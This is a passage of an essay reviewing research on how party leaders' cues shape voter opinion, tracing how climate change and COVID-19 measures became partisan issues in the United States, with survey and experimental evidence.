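*Voters follow their leaders despite what other party elites say and do* (Agadjanian, 2020) describes a survey experiment on what might weaken a leader's influence, run with nearly 2,500 Americans in early 2018. Republicans read about a fictitious liberal infrastructure bill, and Democrats read about a fictitious conservative free trade bill. Half of the Republicans learned that Trump supported the bill, and half of the Democrats learned that Barack Obama did. Some of these people also learned that their party's members of Congress opposed the bill, and others read extra details chosen to make it unattractive.

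Trump and Obama both raised support among their own partisans. Opposition from congressional Republicans had practically no effect on Trump's influence, while opposition from congressional Democrats reduced Obama's, though a sizable part remained. Unattractive policy details did little to weaken either leader's influence. Even Republicans who favored small government followed Trump just as much after reading about the infrastructure bill's heavy public spending.

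Agadjanian compares this with Trump's order to withdraw American troops from Syria in December 2018. In April 2018, 31% of Republicans supported withdrawal and 35% opposed it. Days after the announcement, 55% supported it and 28% opposed it. Most Republican senators then spent a month criticizing the decision, but opinion had barely changed by the next poll, with 56% in favor and 27% against.

A 24-point rise in support is far larger than anything in the letter experiment. Trump was much better known than a state legislator, and news coverage of the order was heavy. But the polls didn't follow the same people, and the first two were eight months apart. Trump also said that the Islamic State had been defeated. Some Republicans may have taken that as a good reason to bring the troops home, so part of the rise may have been a response to that claim rather than to Trump taking a side.

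### Whether arguments still matter

Leaders might influence voters by adding one more consideration to those that voters already weigh, or by stopping them from weighing anything else. Safeguards that depend on public argument would be much more likely to fail in the second case.

Some of the best-known evidence for the second possibility comes from Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*. They ran experiments on people's opinions about oil drilling and about a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the United States as children. Some participants read that the two parties were close together, with members on both sides of the issue. Others read that the parties were far apart and each united. The researchers also varied whether participants saw strong or weak arguments for each side.

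People tended to go with the stronger argument when the parties seemed close together. When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their own party even if the other side had the better argument, and they became more confident in the opinions they formed this way. This suggests that an argument about a new issue may persuade people in both parties early on but fail a year later, after the parties have taken opposing sides.

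Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from a much wider range of material, covering 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. They told some participants that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leaders' positions influenced people's opinions, but the messages were about as persuasive with the opposing cue as without it. Rand explains that people treated the cue and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence and combined them. Brailey and Kelly independently reanalyzed the data, and the main results held up.

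Tappin and colleagues' findings can be reconciled with Agadjanian's. Suppose a policy has 50% support among a leader's partisans, the leader's endorsement adds 10 points, and a good argument against the policy subtracts 4. Support among partisans who encounter both will be 56%. The argument has the same effect whether or not the leader has spoken, as Tappin and colleagues found, and the endorsement has the same effect whether or not people have read the argument, as Agadjanian found. Voters who follow their leader after reading a contrary argument haven't necessarily ignored it, since it may have moved them less than the endorsement did.

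The conflict with Druckman and colleagues is more serious. By 2023, Americans already knew that the parties were far apart, so arguments should have lost much of their force if the earlier result applied generally. They hadn't, at least when people saw one message at a time. Druckman and colleagues had people weigh competing arguments of different quality, which is harder and perhaps more realistic. Still, two issues are a weak basis for a general claim about how people reason, and the evidence from 24 issues deserves more weight.

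*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments on why people use party cues. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of the cues, but encouraging them to think harder did not. This is what we would expect if people use cues as a shortcut when they know little else. Agadjanian, by contrast, found that information made little difference, though he tested only one bill in each party, and the extra details were meant to put people off rather than simply inform them. Telling people what a policy would do therefore looks like a more promising way to limit the effect of party cues than urging them to think carefully.

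### Where cues do less

The effect of a cue depends heavily on the issue. The effects in the review by Leeper and Slothuus varied so widely that the result for one policy is a poor guide to the result for another. Abortion is a well-known example of an issue where cues have a small effect. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* cites an experiment by Kevin Arceneaux in which party cues had little effect on abortion attitudes. Most people already know what they think about abortion and where the parties stand, so they learn little from a cue.

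Party loyalty can also matter less when people have facts that bear directly on the question. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, people tended to blame officials from the other party. The same article describes research by Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo in which people's judgments were less partisan when they knew each official's job.

People who care about an issue may also be harder to lead. Agadjanian admits that he used technical policies that got little public attention, and that voters may defer less on easier and more important questions. The Danish reversals show that this resistance is limited, because few policies matter more to people than their unemployment benefits and pensions.

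Politicians' influence over voters has limits. Slothuus studied an earlier case in which a major Danish party suddenly changed how it presented an issue (*When Can Political Parties Lead Public Opinion?*). Its supporters' policy preferences moved, but strong partisans did not accept the new line uncritically. Broockman and Butler similarly warn that their results don't mean politicians can convince constituents of anything or always escape punishment. Each voter in their study received one letter about one disagreement, so a legislator who took unpopular positions every week, while an opponent advertised each of them, might do much worse.

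Emerging issues have few of these protections. People may still resist a cue if they quickly connect the issue to something they care about, as Danes with strong views on the European Union did with the patent court.

### When voters or activists move first

Voters also constrain the positions leaders take. Politicians usually avoid positions they expect their supporters to reject, so voters mostly hear cues for positions they are likely to accept. If a party considers ten positions and drops the seven that would anger its supporters, researchers who study the other three will find that voters follow their party every time, even though the voters determined most of the outcome before the party said anything.

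Researchers can avoid this problem by running experiments in which they choose the cues, but a real leader might never make the statements they test. Such experiments can show that voters would follow a leader to an unexpected position, but not how often leaders would risk taking one.

Pressure can also come from below, as it did when activists on civil rights and abortion gained influence over nominations. Someone who looked only at what happened after candidates spoke would have seen voters following leaders and missed the activists who had chosen those candidates. Neil O'Brian argues that voters' racial attitudes were already connected to their other cultural views, which would give ordinary voters a similar influence on leaders.

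Research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, shows that voters may bring partisan leanings to an unfamiliar subject. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* describes a 2025 experiment that varied the party of the person providing information about geoengineering. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support among Democrats was 5.95 when the source was a Democrat and 5.54 when the source was a Republican. Among Republicans, it was 3.85 with a Republican source and 3.48 with a Democratic one.

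The source's party therefore moved each group by about 0.4 points. But Democrats were more supportive than Republicans by about 2.5 points when a Democrat provided the information and by about 1.7 points when a Republican did, so most of the gap was there whoever was speaking. This suggests that a division over an older issue can carry over to a new one, and that a well-chosen messenger will only partly close it. It doesn't prove that voters reached their views unaided, because some of the gap may come from cues they had already heard about climate change.

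### How large are the effects?

Most experiments present a party cue in one conspicuous sentence. News stories mix it with other details and often leave readers to work out what the party wants. In *The effect of real-news party cues* (2025), Rasmus Skytte tested 70 real articles about political proposals, with and without their party cues, on representative samples totaling 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects on policy opinions. This study probably measures the effect of reading one article better than the older experiments do, but it doesn't measure the effect of months of similar coverage.

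The effects also depend on who gives the cue. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) reports a survey in which some people saw political statements attributed to an unnamed Democrat, Republican or independent, and others saw the same statements without a label. The labels barely affected whether people agreed. An anonymous Republican has no particular authority among Republicans, and many of the statements may have been recognizably partisan without a label.

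Cues from leaders and parties can make their own partisans more favorable to a policy and the other party's partisans less favorable. *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship* (Coppock 2025) reanalyzed the experiments in a recent book on partisanship and found that a party's support for a policy had both effects. Nicholson's 2008 experiments found only the second, which now looks more like a peculiarity of that year's campaign than a general rule. Coppock also warns against using such experiments to judge how growing hostility between the parties affects society, because they change the cue and not the hostility.

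Small effects matter more if they outlast the survey. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt showed American adults party cues on five policy issues and asked for their opinions again a few days later. Roughly half of the effect remained. People had apparently learned something from the cue, although a few days is short compared with the life of a political issue.

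Older estimates may also be too high. *The Minimal, Parallel Modern Effect of Courts on Public Opinion* pools the results of 21 experiments on whether court rulings change people's minds. The estimated effects fell sharply as studies became better able to detect small ones. Experiments since 2010 found an average effect of just 0.06 standard deviations, which would be 1.5 points on a 100-point scale if answers had a standard deviation of 25 points. People may feel less loyalty to courts than to parties, but small studies produce exaggerated estimates in both fields because only large results stand out from the noise and seem worth publishing.

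I expect a single cue from an ordinary politician or an unnamed party member to shift opinion by about 2 to 6 points on a 100-point scale. The letters and the geoengineering experiment both produced shifts in that range. A famous leader who takes an unexpected position on an obscure policy could plausibly move supporters by 10 points or more, and the Syria polls suggest 20 is possible. The effects should be largest among loyal supporters who have heard the cue and know little else about the policy, and close to zero among people who never hear it or who made up their minds long ago.

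Even the lower figures are enough to divide the parties. If a leader's cue moves the leader's own supporters 3 points towards a position and the other party's supporters 3 points away from it, a gap of 6 points opens between them. An equally effective cue from the other party's leader, opposing the position, would widen the gap to 12 points. Later exchanges would probably add less, since many people would already have taken a side.

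## How did climate change become a partisan issue in the United States?

One exchange of cues might open a gap of about 12 points between the parties. The gap over climate change is now more than four times as wide, and it took almost thirty years to reach that size. Since 1997, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans when the effects of global warming will begin. One possible answer is that they have already begun, and the table shows the share in each party who chose it. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, report the figures up to 2016. Those for 2026 come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

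| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 |
| 2005 | 64% | 41% | 23 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2012 | 65% | 40% | 25 |
| 2015 | 75% | 34% | 41 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

Gallup interviews only a few hundred supporters of each party per survey, so small changes from year to year may be due to chance. Some of the long-run change may come from people switching parties.

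At first, Democrats' views on whether global warming had begun changed more than Republicans' did. Between 1997 and 2008, the share who told Gallup it had begun rose by 24 points among Democrats and fell by only 6 among Republicans. But Republicans' views changed more on whether the news exaggerated the seriousness of global warming. Over the same years, the share who thought it did rose from 37% to 59% among Republicans and fell from 27% to 17% among Democrats. Republicans apparently lost trust in news about warming before many of them stopped believing that it had begun.

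### From the 1988 drought to Kyoto

For most of the 1980s, Americans paid little attention to scientists' warnings. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, date the rise in attention to the summer of 1988, when the country had its worst drought in 50 years and Congress held hearings on global warming. George H. W. Bush, the Republican presidential candidate that year, promised to act on the greenhouse effect, but his administration opposed an international treaty. This set off an argument in the media about whether the planet was warming at all. Then the drought ended, other problems took over the news, and the public lost interest.

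None of this divided voters by party. The political scientist Megan Mullin, who reviewed 25 years of research on climate opinion with Patrick Egan, told the Niskanen Center that Democrats and Republicans responded to the problem the same way when it first emerged. The Bush administration's opposition was a cue, but voters could hardly follow it because the subject had dropped out of the news.

In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reported a new consensus that warming was real and that human activity was causing it. Governments planned to negotiate a treaty in Kyoto, Japan, at the end of 1997. President Clinton, a Democrat, began a campaign to win public support for it with a televised White House conference on October 6. Clinton and Vice President Al Gore presented global warming as a threat, while many prominent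 Republicans expressed doubt. The main television networks carried 12 stories on the subject between July and September, and 224 between October and December.

Krosnick and colleagues surveyed 688 adults just before the campaign and another 725 just after it. Overall opinion barely changed. The share who thought the world had been warming went from 77% to 79%. But the researchers' own summary, Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*, reports that strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. The share of strong Democrats who thought warming had been happening rose from 72% to 86%, while the share of strong Republicans barely changed (68% to 69%). On whether the world would warm in the future, the share of strong Republicans who thought it would fell from 67% to 55%, while the share of strong Democrats barely changed (75% to 76%).

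A sample of 700 includes only a small number of strong partisans. If about a sixth of each sample were strong Democrats and another sixth strong Republicans, the change in a gap would have a margin of error of about 16 points, and neither of these gaps grew by more than 13. Two other gaps, on pollution limits for businesses and on pollution rules for countries that receive American aid, grew by 9 and 7 points. Chance is a less likely explanation because all four gaps grew, but the same people in each sample answered all four questions, so this is weaker evidence than if different people had answered each one.

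The partisan gap on whether warming had been happening grew most among people who said they knew little or nothing about global warming, from 1 point to 20. Among people who said they knew more, it grew from 9 points to 11. This may not contradict Zaller, who expected the most attentive people to divide most, because knowing about global warming isn't the same as following politics. Coverage this heavy could also carry a partisan message to people who would normally have missed it.

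In the last three months of 1997, 79% of television stories included someone who said global warming was real, and only 8% included someone who doubted it. If viewers had absorbed the arguments in proportion to how often they heard them, strong Republicans should have become more convinced. The count left out talk radio and business groups' advertisements, where doubt was probably more common.

### Joint appeals and the cap-and-trade fight

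The Kyoto debate left only a small gap between ordinary Democrats and Republicans, though members of Congress were already far apart. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, has scored their votes since 1970, and Dunlap and colleagues use those scores to show how a modest difference between the parties became what they call a chasm. Most of the widening among voters came later, over the 2000s. In 2006, Gore released *An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary about global warming, and in 2007 he and the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize. By March 2008, public concern was the highest it had been for years, and the gap between Democratic and Republican voters had reached 34 points.

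Some leaders tried to make the issue less partisan. In the 2008 presidential campaign, Barack Obama and his Republican opponent, John McCain, both supported cap and trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit. That spring, Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker, appeared together in a television advertisement saying that the country had to deal with climate change. The partisan gap was 36 points a year later, so these appeals did not visibly narrow it.

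This is a poor test of whether joint appeals work, because nobody knows how wide the gap would have been without them. In addition, a group founded by Gore paid for the advertisement. *Elite influence on public attitudes about climate policy* (Van Boven and Sherman, 2021) describes an Australian experiment that provides better evidence. Supporters of the Greens and of the conservative parties moved closer together on an emissions trading plan when they learned that leaders of both main parties supported it. They moved further apart on the country's renewable energy targets when they learned that conservative leaders had proposed cutting those targets. A joint appeal can therefore work, at least when people have no reason to doubt that the agreement is real.

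The American candidates' agreement on climate change did not last beyond the election. Dunlap and colleagues recount that Republican leaders met over dinner on the evening of Obama's inauguration to plan how to undermine his administration. In June 2009, the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor, but the Senate never voted on it. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that grew quickly that year, made opposition to climate policy part of its program. Between March 2008 and March 2010, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell from 42% to 29%.

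The gap then shrank to 25 points by 2012, when the bill had failed and climate policy was much less prominent. It was back to 41 points by 2015, as the Obama administration prepared new limits on emissions from power plants. One would expect this pattern if the gap depended on how intensely leaders were arguing in public, though a poll with a few hundred people in each party can't establish that. A later drop in public conflict did not bring the gap anywhere near its 1997 size.

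Donald Trump's administrations have cast doubt on climate change and reversed earlier policies. Between 2001 and March 2026, the share of Democrats who attributed warming mainly to human activity rose from 72% to 90%, while the share of Republicans fell from 52% to 28%. According to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), a March 2026 Pew poll found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal action on climate. That gap has been at least 51 points throughout the ten years that Pew has asked the question. Pew Research Center (2026) also reports that 68% of Democrats, but only about a fifth of Republicans, think climate change is harming people in the United States a great deal or quite a bit.

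### Why evolution is different

The dates fit the idea that voters followed their leaders. Conservatives might instead doubt climate science because they distrust scientists in general, but that distrust looks too small to explain the climate gap. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway (2022) describe a crisis of conservative trust in science, in contrast to fairly steady trust among the public as a whole. But in 2018 the parties differed by only 9 points in their confidence in the scientific community, compared with more than 30 points on whether warming had begun.

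Tesler (2017), *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, offers a more direct test by comparing climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical of climate change. Attention to the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it made no difference to their skepticism about evolution.

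Attention to political news mattered more for conservatives' views on global warming than for their views on evolution. Tesler attributes this to politicians, who regularly give conservatives reasons to doubt global warming but say little about evolution. People presumably form their views on evolution elsewhere, such as in church, whether or not they follow the news. If conservatives rejected climate science out of a general suspicion of experts, attention to the news should have mattered about equally for both subjects.

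Education shows a similar pattern. In graphs by Tesler published in *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011), on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, better-educated conservatives were more likely than other conservatives to doubt global warming, but not necessarily more likely to deny evolution. Dunlap and colleagues combined Gallup polls from 2009 to 2016. The share of Democrats who thought warming had begun was 64% among those without a college degree and 81% among graduates, while the Republican figures were almost the same, at 35% and 36%. The partisan gap was therefore 29 points among people without a degree and 45 among graduates.

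Tesler found that in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a party issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about global warming. The same kind of people, with much the same values, later became the most skeptical. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that leaders' political messages changed conservatives' minds, because a fixed trait can't explain a reversal.

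The United States was the only country Tesler studied where interest in politics significantly predicted both more skepticism about climate change among conservatives and more belief in it among liberals. Party leaders elsewhere were less divided, and in Britain the main parties agreed for years that emissions had to fall.

Other countries also have a left-right division on climate change. Columbia Public Health's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum* reports that right-leaning people trusted climate scientists less than left-leaning people did across 26 countries, with the largest difference in wealthy democracies and English-speaking countries. Values may therefore produce some division almost anywhere. But Tesler found that the division widens with people's interest in politics only in the United States.

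Tesler also ran a national survey experiment, which suggests that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not change doubts about evolution. Each of these comparisons has a weakness. People choose how much news to watch, countries differ in many ways besides their politicians, and a survey experiment lasts only a few minutes. Because these weaknesses are different, it is unlikely that they all produced the same false result.

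### Did Democrats cause a Republican backlash?

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democratic leaders had more to do with changing Republicans' minds about climate change than Republican leaders did, though one would expect the reverse. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into two measures of climate skepticism, an annual one for 1986 to 2014 and a quarterly one for 2001 to 2014. They then used software to measure possible causes of skepticism in news coverage from the same years, including how often politicians from each party gave cues about climate change.

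Climate skepticism was especially closely associated with cues from Democrats, both among Republican voters and in the whole population. If Republican voters had only been following their own leaders, their skepticism should have risen and fallen mainly with what Republican politicians said. Democrats such as Gore were calling for action, so Republicans who became more skeptical were moving away from that message. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Republicans used Democratic politicians as a guide to what to oppose.

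ScienceBlog describes interviews with four former members of Congress who served at the time, two from each party. All four said that Republican disagreement had increased as climate change became closely associated with Democrats. One of the Democrats, Tim Wirth, recalled that supporting action on climate change had come to mean supporting Al Gore.

The polls and news stories can't show that Democratic cues caused the skepticism. Suppose Democrats announce a plan to tax carbon and defend it on the news, while coal companies buy advertisements against it and radio hosts attack it. If Republican skepticism then rises, the advertisements or the radio hosts may have caused the entire increase. Causation could also run the other way, with Democrats speaking out more often because they have noticed that skepticism is growing. And the news stories measure only what journalists reported, which may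 differ from what Republican voters heard.

Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment that showed party cues to about 3,000 Americans. The results support the claim that Democratic cues can make Republicans more skeptical, and advertisements and radio hosts can't explain them. But the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and most Americans already knew which party cared about the climate. Their reactions may be a poor guide to how Republicans responded to Gore in 1997.

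Other experiments give mixed evidence on how common such a backlash is. In a study that Zhou (2016) describes, Republicans who read messages in favor of climate action became more opposed to government action and more certain of their opposition. The effects were two to three times as large among those with a strong interest in politics. Dunlap and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies of climate messages and found that most reported no effect or a modest positive one, and only some reported a backlash. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's 24-issue experiment provides even less support for a backlash, since arguments remained persuasive when a party leader disagreed with them.

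The backlash also can't explain the large shift among Democrats before 2008, which looks more like voters following their own leaders. Democrats may have had their own backlash since then. The share of Democrats who worried a great deal about climate change averaged 49% between 2009 and 2016 and has averaged 69% since 2017, a period dominated by Donald Trump, whom they disliked and who dismissed the problem. Among Republicans, the share fell only from 15% to 11%. These averages don't separate Democrats' reaction to Trump from their response to their own leaders, to wildfires and storms, or to new research.

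### Why Republican leaders changed sides

Elite cues explain how a division among politicians could spread to voters, but not why Republican politicians, whose presidential candidates promised to act in 1988 and again in 2008, became so opposed to climate action. Some explanations usually offered as alternatives to elite cues are better understood as answers to that question.

Dunlap and colleagues emphasize organized denial by a network of fossil fuel companies, business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, conservative think tanks, websites and a small number of dissenting scientists, who worked to cast doubt on climate science. The network could have influenced voters directly, which would be an alternative explanation to elite cues. In the one experiment they found that tested denial against messages in favor of action, the denial message reduced belief in climate change, while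 the favorable messages had no effect. But few doubters appeared in ordinary news coverage during the 1997 debate, when the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans were diverging. Direct persuasion by the network probably mattered more later, when conservatives had more media outlets of their own.

There is stronger evidence that the network influenced politicians. Americans for Prosperity, a group funded by the industrialists Charles and David Koch and other conservative donors, supported Republican candidates while pressing them to take more conservative positions. It also helped turn the protests of 2009 against climate legislation. Republicans who still favored climate action had to worry about losing donations and, increasingly, their next primary. Robert Inglis of South Carolina, one of the four former members of Congress who gave interviews, proposed a carbon tax in 2009 and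 lost his primary in 2010. Climate was not the only reason, since he had also voted for the unpopular bank rescue of 2008, but other Republicans could easily conclude that supporting climate action was risky.

Pressure from donors and activists explains what cues elites gave, so it is compatible with the elite-cue explanation. Some evidence from other countries also suggests that politicians were not simply repeating their voters' views. AlphaGalileo's *Political representatives more polarized on climate change than their constituents* (2026) summarizes an eight-country study that found right-wing representatives were more skeptical of human-caused climate change than right-wing voters were.

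The influence of conservative media is hard to separate from that of elite cues, because well-known television hosts are partisan leaders in the broad sense. Van Boven and Sherman describe a study that tracked opinion in 2018 and 2019 on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in clean energy and jobs. At first, its contents were popular in both parties. Republican opposition grew as prominent Democrats such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez endorsed the plan, and support fell most among Republicans who watched Fox News. Fox viewers may have been more likely than other Republicans to turn against it anyway. Even so, the study suggests that media coverage can make a backlash much larger by informing more people that the other party supports a policy.

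Another explanation is that people deny a problem because they dislike the remedy, which the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named "solution aversion" in a 2014 paper. If the only remedy for global warming is more government regulation, a person who hates regulation has a motive to deny the problem. For this reason, Mullin thinks that views about policy shape beliefs about science more than the reverse, and that many researchers have the order backwards. The communication researcher Graham Dixon tested messages on American conservatives and told the Niskanen Center that messages about free-market solutions could make them more accepting of climate change. A message about scientific agreement and a religious message had little effect.

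Solution aversion explains why Republicans rather than Democrats became the skeptics, which elite cues alone do not. In the experiments by Macy and colleagues, luck could decide which party took which side. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for climate change, because the proposed remedies were taxes, treaties and regulation.

Aversion to regulation is less successful at explaining when ordinary Republicans changed their minds. Attentive conservatives in the 1990s disliked regulation too, but they believed the scientists. In the fall of 1997, 84% of strong Republicans said the government should limit air pollution from businesses, and 80% still said so after the Kyoto debate. Dislike of such limits can't have been the main reason their belief in future warming fell by 12 points over the same months. A treaty that raised energy prices might have bothered them more, and fewer Americans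 were willing to pay higher utility bills after the debate than before it. Aversion to regulation was probably stronger among Republican donors and politicians, who had thought about what cutting emissions would involve, and it would then have reached most voters through them.

People's broader values also clearly matter. In 2016, 89% of liberal Democrats and 30% of conservative Republicans thought warming had begun, a gap of 59 points, compared with 34 between the parties as a whole. But Americans' basic values did not change nearly fast enough to widen the gap between the parties from 4 points to 34 in eleven years. More plausibly, people learned over those years which position on climate change went with the values they already had.

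The economy is the weakest of these explanations. The 2008 financial crisis and the recession that followed could well have made people less willing to worry about the climate. Between 2008 and 2010, the share who thought warming had begun fell by 6 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans. The recession may explain the decline the parties shared, but it doesn't explain the gap between them, which grew by 30 points during eleven years of mostly good economic times, narrowed in 2011 and 2012 while unemployment was still high, and widened again during the recovery.

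### The same policy from different parties

A partisan division can sustain itself once people associate a policy with one party, whatever first led politicians to take sides. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, tested this by describing the same climate policy to everyone and varying which party had proposed it. Both Democrats and Republicans supported the policy more when it came from their own party's politicians. This was true of cap and trade, which progressives have tended to prefer, and of a carbon tax that returns its revenue to the public, which conservatives have tended to prefer because it doesn't enlarge the government.

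A later experiment used a real carbon tax proposal that Washington State voters were about to decide on in 2016. Politicians from both parties had endorsed it and others from both parties had opposed it, so the researchers could tell one group about Democratic supporters and Republican opponents, and a second group about Republican supporters and Democratic opponents, without inventing anything. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in both groups, but the gap was smaller in the second group, as it had been in the geoengineering experiment when the messenger was changed.

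Van Boven and colleagues also asked participants to guess how much the average Democrat and the average Republican would support each policy. People exaggerated how strongly Republicans would oppose a Democratic proposal and how strongly Democrats would oppose a Republican one, even when guessing about their own party. A Republican who liked a Democratic plan might therefore have kept quiet or turned against it, wrongly believing that other Republicans strongly opposed it.

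These guesses predicted people's own opinions, especially guesses about their own party. Once the researchers controlled for them, the proposer's party no longer had a statistically significant effect. Van Boven and Sherman infer that politicians influence voters largely by signaling what other people in their party think. They are less convinced that voters treat politicians as expert advisers, because the people who were best informed about climate policy responded more strongly to party cues.

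That last finding seems to conflict with Tappin and McKay's experiments, in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues. The difference may lie in how people became informed. Tappin and McKay gave facts to people chosen at random. People who already know a lot about climate policy have usually learned it by following politics, which also gives them strong party loyalties and a good sense of who is on which side.

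The evidence that social norms explain the effect is also weaker than it looks because it is correlational, as Van Boven and Sherman acknowledge. People who dislike a plan may assume that fellow partisans dislike it too, in which case their own opinions shape their beliefs about what the group thinks.

Their surveys also found much more agreement than Gallup's. In 2014 and 2016, most of the Republicans they interviewed accepted that climate change was happening and caused by human activity, while Gallup found that only 34% and 41% of Republicans thought its effects had already begun. Some of the difference arises because people can believe the climate is changing but expect the effects to come later. Wording may account for more of it. Van Boven and Sherman report that agreement across the parties is especially high when a survey explains what climate change means instead of just using the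 phrase. When a survey uses only the familiar political phrase, some people may answer to show which side they are on.

If people's mistaken beliefs about what others in their party think do keep Republicans and Democrats divided on climate change, correcting those beliefs should reduce the division. Researchers could test this by telling some Republicans that Republican senators support a carbon tax and others that most Republican voters do. If the message about voters worked as well as the one about senators, supporters of a climate policy could win over Republicans without first persuading any politicians.

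## How did pandemic measures become partisan within weeks?

The partisan gap over climate change grew over decades. The parties divided much faster over COVID-19. By late March 2020, about nine weeks after a member of Congress first tweeted about the disease, Democrats and Republicans differed in how worried they were and how they behaved. In Zaller's terms, leaders' messages reached nearly the whole public because almost everyone was following the news, and people had little to weigh against those messages because few Americans had settled views on how to behave in a pandemic.

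### Congress divides in February

*Twitter posts reveal polarization in Congress on COVID-19* (Grabmeier, 2020) describes a study by Jon Green, Skyler Cranmer and colleagues of all 30,887 tweets that members of Congress sent about COVID-19 between January 17 and March 31, 2020. The researchers built a program that learned which words were typical of each party, and used it to predict each member's party from the text and date of a tweet. The predictions were correct 76% of the time.

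The classifier guesses correctly more often when the parties' messages differ more. It did poorly in the first full week, which suggests that Democrats and Republicans were writing about the virus in similar terms. Its accuracy then rose quickly and peaked in the week beginning February 9. It dipped in early and mid-March, then rose again late in the month as the parties argued over economic relief.

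Democrats sent 19,803 of the tweets, so a program that guessed "Democrat" every time would have been right 64% of the time, which makes the 76% less impressive. Members of the two parties could also use different words without contradicting each other. The word "health" appeared in 26% of Democrats' tweets and 15% of Republicans'. Democrats wrote more about public health and American workers, while Republicans wrote more about national unity, China and business, and compared the pandemic to a war. A voter who read only the Republican tweets might have thought of the virus mainly as a problem with China, but wouldn't necessarily have thought it harmless. Box-Steffensmeier and Moses (2021), in *Meaningful messaging*, found that the tone of the parties' messages about the pandemic also differed.

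President Trump contradicted the Democrats more directly. Gadarian and colleagues note that as early as January, his administration was comparing the virus to seasonal flu and saying it was under control. Democrats in Congress meanwhile tweeted about the virus more often than Republicans did. The gap widened after California found the first case of community spread, an infection with no known source abroad, and again after Trump declared a national emergency in mid-March. Each party's voters were therefore hearing different amounts of warning as well as different kinds. In Canada, by contrast, no member of parliament from any of the three main parties tweeted that concern was overblown, according to *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*.

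### The public in March

When Gadarian and colleagues surveyed Americans on March 20–23, 77% of respondents said they were avoiding gatherings and 36% said they had quarantined themselves. Democrats were about 12 points more likely than Republicans to say each of these.

Republicans were more cautious than Democrats on some policies. They were much more supportive of restricting international travel, and also more willing to tax imports and to delay elections until the threat had passed. Democrats were more supportive of publicly funded testing and treatment. Most of these positions resemble older disagreements about immigration, trade and health care, so people may have been applying their existing views to a new problem, as Americans seem to have done with geoengineering. That explanation works less well for behavior such as handwashing, because the parties had never disagreed about it.

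Phone location data support the survey answers. In *Polarization and Public Health*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) found that people did less social distancing in areas with more Republicans. This held after they adjusted for public policies, population density, and local cases and deaths. In their own survey, Republicans and Democrats also disagreed about their personal risk and about how severe the pandemic would become.

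Politicians' messages had diverged more than a month before the March survey, which fits the idea that voters followed their leaders. But one survey can't show when during those weeks the public divided, or whether it had ever been united. Researchers get better evidence by comparing places that a cue reached with places it didn't.

### Governors ask people to stay home

The federal government left most decisions about restrictions to the states, so governors became an important source of cues. Democratic governors generally acted sooner. By March 21, 16 Democratic governors and only 4 Republican ones had used social media to encourage people to stay home. The typical Democratic governor began encouraging people to stay home six or seven days before ordering them to, compared with only one day for the typical Republican governor.

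Grossman, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention*, measured the effect of these messages in 3,100 counties, using location data from up to 21 million devices a day. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places affected by an event with the change over the same period in similar places that were not. The event was a governor's first tweet encouraging people to stay home. Governors usually repeated the message at press conferences and elsewhere, so the tweet mainly marks when the message began.

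The message raised the median time people spent at home by about 10 minutes a day. The formal orders that followed added about 8 minutes, so the request to stay home had roughly as much effect as the orders. The message added 21 minutes in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 10 minutes in counties that had voted for Trump.

That difference came almost entirely from states with Republican governors. In those states, the message added 28.6 minutes in the median Democratic county and 3.7 in the median Republican county. In states with Democratic governors, Democratic and Republican counties showed no clear difference.

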